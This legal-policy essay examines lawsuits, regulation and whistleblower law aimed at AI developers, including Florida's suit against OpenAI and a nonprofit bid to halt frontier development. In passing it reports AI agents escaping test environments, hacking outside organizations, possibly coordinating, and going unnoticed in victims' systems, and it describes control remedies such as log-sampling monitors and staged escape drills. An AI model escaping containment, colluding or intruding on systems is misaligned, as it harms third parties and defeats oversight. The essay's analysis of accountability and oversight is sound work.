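A federal law that overrode state AI safety laws could also block lawsuits over harm caused by AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models in all three states. Congress could replace that standard with a federal one and still allow lawsuits. But the statute in *Riegel* barred certain state "requirements", and the Supreme Court held that these included the duties that juries enforce in negligence cases. If Congress used similar words for AI, it could shield developers from liability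 without mentioning liability. Victims would need a clause that expressly preserved their right to sue.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the news site Transformer, says strong AI legislation has become much more likely. President Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Hearings may produce results sooner than new laws, because a committee can demand a developer's documents without the president's agreement.

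### Why these laws depend on insiders

A state cannot easily tell whether a developer is following its framework. If the framework requires two people to watch every hacking test, only the company's staff know whether both were there. Illinois's auditors should help from 2028, but they will visit once a year and may not know what to ask for.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must produce "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This is a heavier burden than is usual in civil cases. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to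 raise concerns internally.

These protections apply only to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. They don't cover reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR, although developers rely on these evaluators to check their models. Illinois has a similar list that adds its emergency management agency but not the auditors it requires developers to hire. An engineer who told an auditor about a hidden problem would therefore need protection from another law.

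OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers shows why this could matter. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

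The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job and that the company had objected to how it was done. In a letter, all three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared or which rules they broke. A developer has good reasons to control some information even when it works with an evaluator. For instance, details of an unfixed security flaw could help an attacker. But if OpenAI had authorized the researchers to discuss its models with METR and fired them because METR learned something embarrassing, other employees would reasonably conclude that speaking candidly could get them fired.

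SB 53 might not protect the researchers in either case, because METR is not on its list. They would have a stronger claim if they had raised the same concerns with their managers or the attorney general and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. California could close the gap by protecting employees who share safety information with an evaluator their company has hired or invited in, while letting the company require them to share it securely.

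## Who can sue, investigate and obtain a court order

A whistleblower can tell the authorities that a developer broke a safety rule, but somebody still has to act on the report. The obvious person to act is the victim of the harm, who often does nothing. Hugging Face has a better claim than most over the July attack but has not sued. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, ruled out legal action for the time being, though he thought there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks.

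### Why victims may not sue

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a dentist's computer network, and the dentist pays $40,000 to have it cleaned up. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers. A contested case against a large developer could easily cost ten times as much as the cleanup, so the dentist would lose money by suing, even with a strong case.

People with small losses can sometimes pool their claims in a class action. In October 2026 a mother and her two children filed one against OpenAI over its collection of children's data, according to Bernard and Hendrix. A class action works when a company has treated thousands of people in the same way, so it is less useful when an agent breaks into ten businesses by ten different routes.

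A business may also have commercial reasons not to sue. OpenAI, for example, is a customer of Hugging Face. If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI's lawyers could demand Hugging Face's security records and use them to argue that the company was partly at fault. A settlement pays families sooner than a trial would and spares them from testifying, but it leaves the legal question open for everyone else. After *Garcia* settled, no appeals court could review whether Character.AI was a product.

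Other victims never learn that anything happened. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed that Claude was in their systems. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of bad behavior by models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that most of those examined so far were not known to have caused real-world harm. Data breach laws mostly require a company to warn its own customers when someone steals their data. They don't clearly require a developer to warn third parties that its agent broke into their systems.

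After some incidents, nobody can sue for much money. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, discussed below, cites news reports that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got past a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. Damages for either incident would be hard to estimate.

### Who can act instead

| | What they must show | Evidence they can demand | What they can win |
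|---|---|---|---|
| Injured person or company | A legal wrong that caused their own injury | Documents and testimony, normally only after suing | Damages |
| State attorney general | A violation of state law, often without proof that a particular person lost anything | Documents and testimony, even before suing | Penalties, refunds and injunctions |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An unfair or deceptive practice | Documents and testimony, even before suing | Injunctions, and penalties mainly for breaking an earlier order |
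| Committee of Congress | A subject on which Congress could legislate | Documents and testimony | Publicity and perhaps a new law, but no damages or injunction |
| Nonprofit using California's UCL | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice that cost it money or property | Documents and testimony, normally only after suing | An injunction and sometimes refunds, but no damages |

In an AI case, a private plaintiff has to describe what the developer did wrong before seeing the developer's logs, and a judge may dismiss the case if the description lacks enough detail. An attorney general can demand the logs before deciding whether to sue. If the developer gives evasive answers, as California says OpenAI did, the state can ask a judge to enforce its demand.

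The FTC has similar powers nationwide. In September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The confirmation came amid scrutiny of security incidents that *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) describes as previously undisclosed. On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) explains that Axios's source expected the agency to question outside AI organizations later. On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

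The FTC is better at investigating companies than at punishing them. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main shortcut for recovering consumers' money. The agency has more power once a company is under an FTC order, because it can seek fines for violations. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012 without paying a penalty, then agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle the agency's claim that it had broken that order.

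A committee of Congress can investigate a company even if it has harmed no one and broken no law. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and the companies' opponents quoted them for years. But a committee depends on others if a company defies it. Congress can vote to hold the company in contempt, but the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also go to court, which may take longer than the two years between congressional elections.

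European regulators can act more directly. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organizations. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents.

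### Florida's suit and its request for a halt

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, four of them under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The others include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable for almost any task while knowing that the chatbot could encourage self-harm, assist violence and give false information. The state also accuses OpenAI of collecting personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

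The trade practices counts are the easiest to prove. A statement is deceptive in Florida if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) notes that laws of this kind often don't require proof that particular people suffered damage. The negligence and product claims are harder because Florida must prove that ChatGPT caused injuries. The state would face the same arguments about suicide, crime and causation as the families who have sued.

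OpenAI first moved Florida's suit to federal court on the grounds that the state had cited a federal children's privacy law. Florida replied that it had cited that law only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under state law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The judge sent the case back to state court, as *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on September 10, but the dispute had taken up most of the summer.

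On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case ends. The order would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT, or misrepresenting its safety (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Florida also wants to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged, and objects to its speaking in the first person.

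Uthmeier also uses OpenAI's calls for restraint against it, writing in the motion that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The argument is clever but not quite fair, since a company can support a slowdown for everybody without consenting to one that binds only itself. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri made much the same point when he told Axios that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

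OpenAI had already announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause helps the company argue that there is no emergency. Florida can answer that the pause is voluntary, so OpenAI can end it when it chooses. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

Florida has a better chance with the parts of this request that would protect children and stop false advertising in Florida, since a Florida judge can plainly order both. It is less clear that a judge should use a case about ChatGPT's effects on Floridians to control how engineers in California train an unreleased model. The motion relies on the July attack and other hacking incidents to justify controlling training, but most of the June complaint is about conversations.

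Florida was already investigating OpenAI before it sued the company and had widened the investigation to include possible criminal charges, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026).

### The eight suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day in October. They share lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical, but each state filed in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix compare the claims with those Meta recently settled with state attorneys general.

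The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe, especially to parents, when it knew they were not. They cite violence, suicide, delusions and dangerous medical advice. They say OpenAI made itself falsely appear safe through its nonprofit status, its unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research, and an age rating for its app that started at 12. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent on ChatGPT, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. These claims all concern the product that people use, but Iowa adds a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

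Pusateri's answer to Florida applies at least as well here, because eight more state courts could impose eight more sets of rules on one company. OpenAI can also contest each claim with the defenses it uses elsewhere, such as the argument that ChatGPT is a service and not a product. But defending claims in nine states is expensive, and documents that one state obtains may help the others. States used this kind of pressure against tobacco companies, which agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, although hardly any of those states had taken a case to a verdict.

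### When is an executive personally liable?

Corporate managers can be personally liable for wrongs they commit, although they are normally not liable for the corporation's debts. In *Frances T. v. Village Green* (1986), a woman in a Los Angeles condominium put up extra outdoor lights after a burglary. The board knew about crime in the complex but ordered her to remove them, and an intruder attacked her the night she turned them off. The Supreme Court of California let her sue the directors personally because they had made the decision that allegedly put her in danger.

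A plaintiff therefore has to connect the chief executive to the decision that caused the harm, because holding the position is not enough. Florida's courts apply a similar rule to deceptive trade practices, asking whether the individual took a direct part in them.

Florida tries to meet this test by alleging that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and that he pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review, despite warnings from OpenAI's own scientists. The claim is serious if emails show that Altman overruled a request for more testing, but much weaker if he relied on a report that the tests were complete, even if the report was wrong.

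A court may dismiss Florida's claims against Altman before reaching that question. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a woman attacked at a 7-Eleven in Florida sued the parent company's president over poor security. Florida's supreme court held that its courts had no power over the president, who worked in Texas and had acted only for the company. Altman lives in California and can argue the same. Courts make an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct, but Florida's fraud count names only OpenAI. The state would have to rely on its claim that Altman personally approved deceptive conduct aimed at Floridians.

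Legislators can make executives answer for more than this. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning to others. The federal food and drug law made him responsible because he had the authority to fix the problem. Congress has not passed a similar law for AI.

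### The suit to stop five developers

On November 12, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They rely on the UCL, and Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks
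- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

Reuters reported that the plaintiffs want a court order against further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. No defendant had filed a response by November 13. Meta declined to comment.

Much of the evidence comes from the developers' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. A Google DeepMind paper warned of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".

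Courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it, and these statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger unforeseeable. But Amodei was estimating what AI in general might do, not the chance that the next version of Claude will do it. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but OpenAI did not exist until that December, so the company can say the statement was not its own. His statement may be more useful in Florida, where he is a defendant.

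The nonprofits must first show that they have standing to sue. Californians voted in 2004 to let private plaintiffs sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers from each company's models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

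This argument has precedent in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' group had spent more than 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The state's supreme court held that this time could count as lost money, provided that the group spent it pursuing its existing mission and not preparing to sue. The nonprofits will need records that separate the two kinds of work for each developer, since hours spent on OpenAI's agents don't show that Meta cost them anything.

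The nonprofits need a law to enforce, and no statute prohibits building AI that is smarter than people. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property, wording that closely follows California's definition of a nuisance. The companies can reply that a private party may sue over a public nuisance only if it suffered a special injury, and that the Unfair Competition Law should not be a way around this rule. They can also argue that California's legislature chose in SB 53 to regulate frontier AI, not to ban it. The hacking claim is stronger because California has a law against hacking.

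**Harm that has not happened yet.** In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2010), two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled that they lacked standing because a "speculative fear of future harm" was not enough. AI companies will say that extinction by superintelligence is just as speculative. But physicists at the collider had published detailed reasons for thinking it safe, while several of these companies say publicly that their technology might kill everyone.

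State courts can also be more willing to act early. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered a company to close a hazardous waste site and remove the waste, although regulators had licensed the site and it had not yet injured anybody. Experts had testified that a disaster was highly probable. One justice wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe. A court that accepted this view could act without finding that a catastrophe was likely, but it would still need better evidence of the risk than executives' guesses.

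**Supervision.** A judge would have to decide what "further development" means. It might cover a new model trained from scratch, a month of extra training on an old one, or a security patch. California courts can decline UCL cases that would make them do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court refused to determine whether a chain of nursing homes employed enough nurses and left that to the health department. Overseeing research programs at five AI companies would be far harder than checking nurse staffing.

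An injunction before trial might also be too expensive for the nonprofits. In California, a private party that wins one normally has to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Public bodies are exempt. If a halt cost the five companies $5 billion a month, most charities couldn't afford a bond for even a small fraction of that.

The best argument for a halt is that no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to sue. If the developers believe their own warnings and cannot reliably control what they are building, it makes no sense to wait for an injury. An order covering all five developers would also remove the excuse that a company cannot slow down while its rivals race ahead. It might carry less legal risk for them than agreeing to slow down together, because another suit accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing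 to do that.

The best argument against such an order is that one judge in San Francisco would be setting policy for the world under a general consumer law. The order would not bind Chinese developers or American ones outside the case, so it might only change who builds the most dangerous systems. It would also delay any medicines and other benefits the next models might bring, a trade-off the judge was not elected to make. This argument should probably defeat a complete halt. It is much weaker against an order that stops a company from testing hacking agents carelessly, because a court can forbid that without deciding whether superintelligence should exist.

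### What a judge could order short of a halt

The simplest court order would require a developer to disclose past incidents. The developer could have to list every time it lost control of a model and tell each outside organization affected, which would help victims who don't know they were harmed. A court-appointed monitor could then compare the list with the developer's raw logs.

A random check has to cover many runs to catch rare events. Suppose a developer does 100,000 test runs and leaves 100 escapes off its list. A monitor who checked 1,000 runs at random would have about a 37% chance of finding none of the missing escapes. With 5,000 runs, the chance falls below 1%. Software can search all the logs, but its results need checking too, since Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents.

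A judge could also set conditions for dangerous tests. For example, a developer might have to hire outside engineers to try to break out of the test environment before each hacking test, stop the test if an agent gets online without permission, and obtain independent approval before restarting. Under such an order, OpenAI could not have resumed its tests on July 7 without that approval. The outside reviewers might also have missed the flaws, but they would have had a reason to ask how the agents got out and whether the agents were working together.

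The monitor could check these rules by staging an escape without warning and timing how long the staff take to stop it, which an honest developer should want to know anyway. The monitor would learn more from this test than from reading the company's procedures.

The 2002 judgment that settled the federal government's antitrust case against Microsoft is a precedent for this kind of supervision. It set up a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code. The judge could decide disputes after the experts had examined Windows, without having to understand it first. An AI developer would worry about outsiders seeing its model weights and unfixed security flaws, but a court can deal with that by requiring the monitor to work on the company's premises and keep the details secret.

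The order's wording has to be exact, because a judge can punish a company for contempt only if the order made clear what it had to do. An engineer can follow, and a monitor can check, an order not to run a hacking test on a machine that can reach the internet, whereas an order to "develop AI safely" would be almost useless. The judge could also require a named executive to certify each quarter that the company had complied, as Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC required of Mark Zuckerberg. An executive who knowingly signed a false certificate could face personal penalties, without any argument about who had made which decision.
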